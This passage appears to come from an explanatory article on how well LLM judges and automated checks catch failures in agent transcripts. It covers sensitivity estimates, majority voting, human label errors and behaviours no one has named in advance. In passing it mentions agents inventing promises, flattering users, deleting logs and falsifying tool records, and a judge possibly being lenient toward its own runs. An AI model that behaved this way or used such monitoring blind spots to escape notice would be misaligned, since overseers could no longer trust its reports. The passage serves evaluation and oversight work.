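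Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model act as the agent for 60 runs and then judge them. A rule-based checker found that 13 had gone wrong. The judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 runs in which software had cut the agent's work short. It may have been lenient towards itself. But the seven failed runs it missed all ended in a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the runs with inserted faults did, so they may have been harder to spot. If so, testing a judge on planted faults can overstate its sensitivity.

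In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated checks with a full human review of their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, they flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

A language model scored each conversation, but the company had never connected these scores to the check that decided whether it passed. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 still passed. The sensitivity of 0 therefore reflects the design of the system more than the model's ability to notice faults. No correction can repair this result, because with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula divides zero by zero.

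Human labels have errors too. In the company's largest review, a sceptical second check confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems. The correction assumes the labels are right, so any errors in them carry over into the estimate.

### Whether several judges help

If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of transcripts, a majority vote would be wrong on only 2.8%, but judges based on the same model tend to share their errors. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter judge three times per transcript with some randomness and took the majority verdict. This tripled the compute without a measurable gain.

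The judge did worst on replies that contained an invented promise. The vote missed 42 of those 50 replies, including 32 that none of the three runs had flagged. Counting a transcript as flagged if any run flagged it raised the sensitivity for this fault from 16% to 36%, but it also raised the false alarms from one to two in 100 clean transcripts.

Different models may share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, but this experiment did not test that. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several judges mainly to find unclear cases for people to settle. The evidence for using human labels is stronger, provided the behaviour is fairly common and the labelled transcripts come from the same model and setting as the rest.

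### Behaviours that nobody named

All these methods estimate how common a behaviour is when someone has already described it. A scanner for deleted logs is presumably about as likely to flag a transcript in which an agent flatters its user as any other transcript. Its sensitivity to flattery is then about equal to its false-alarm rate, so sensitivity + specificity − 1 is about zero, and its flags contain almost no information about flattery however many transcripts it reads.

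This happened with the ordering agent. Its judge could score only the agent's understanding of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as forgetting the contents of the cart, fitted none of these categories. The judge still wrote 114 notes about the cart or about orders the agent had confirmed wrongly, but it scored 113 of them as faults of brand voice, so counting the scores would have made these failures look like a problem with tone.

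An "other" category, like the one in CAISI's rubrics, can reveal such cases, but it can't show that none remain. Measuring a judge's sensitivity to a behaviour requires examples of that behaviour.

If people read 300 random transcripts in full, without a list of behaviours to look for, and find nothing that worries them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the transcripts contain anything they would have recognised as worrying. This bound does not cover problems they would have overlooked, such as a falsified tool record that looks genuine.
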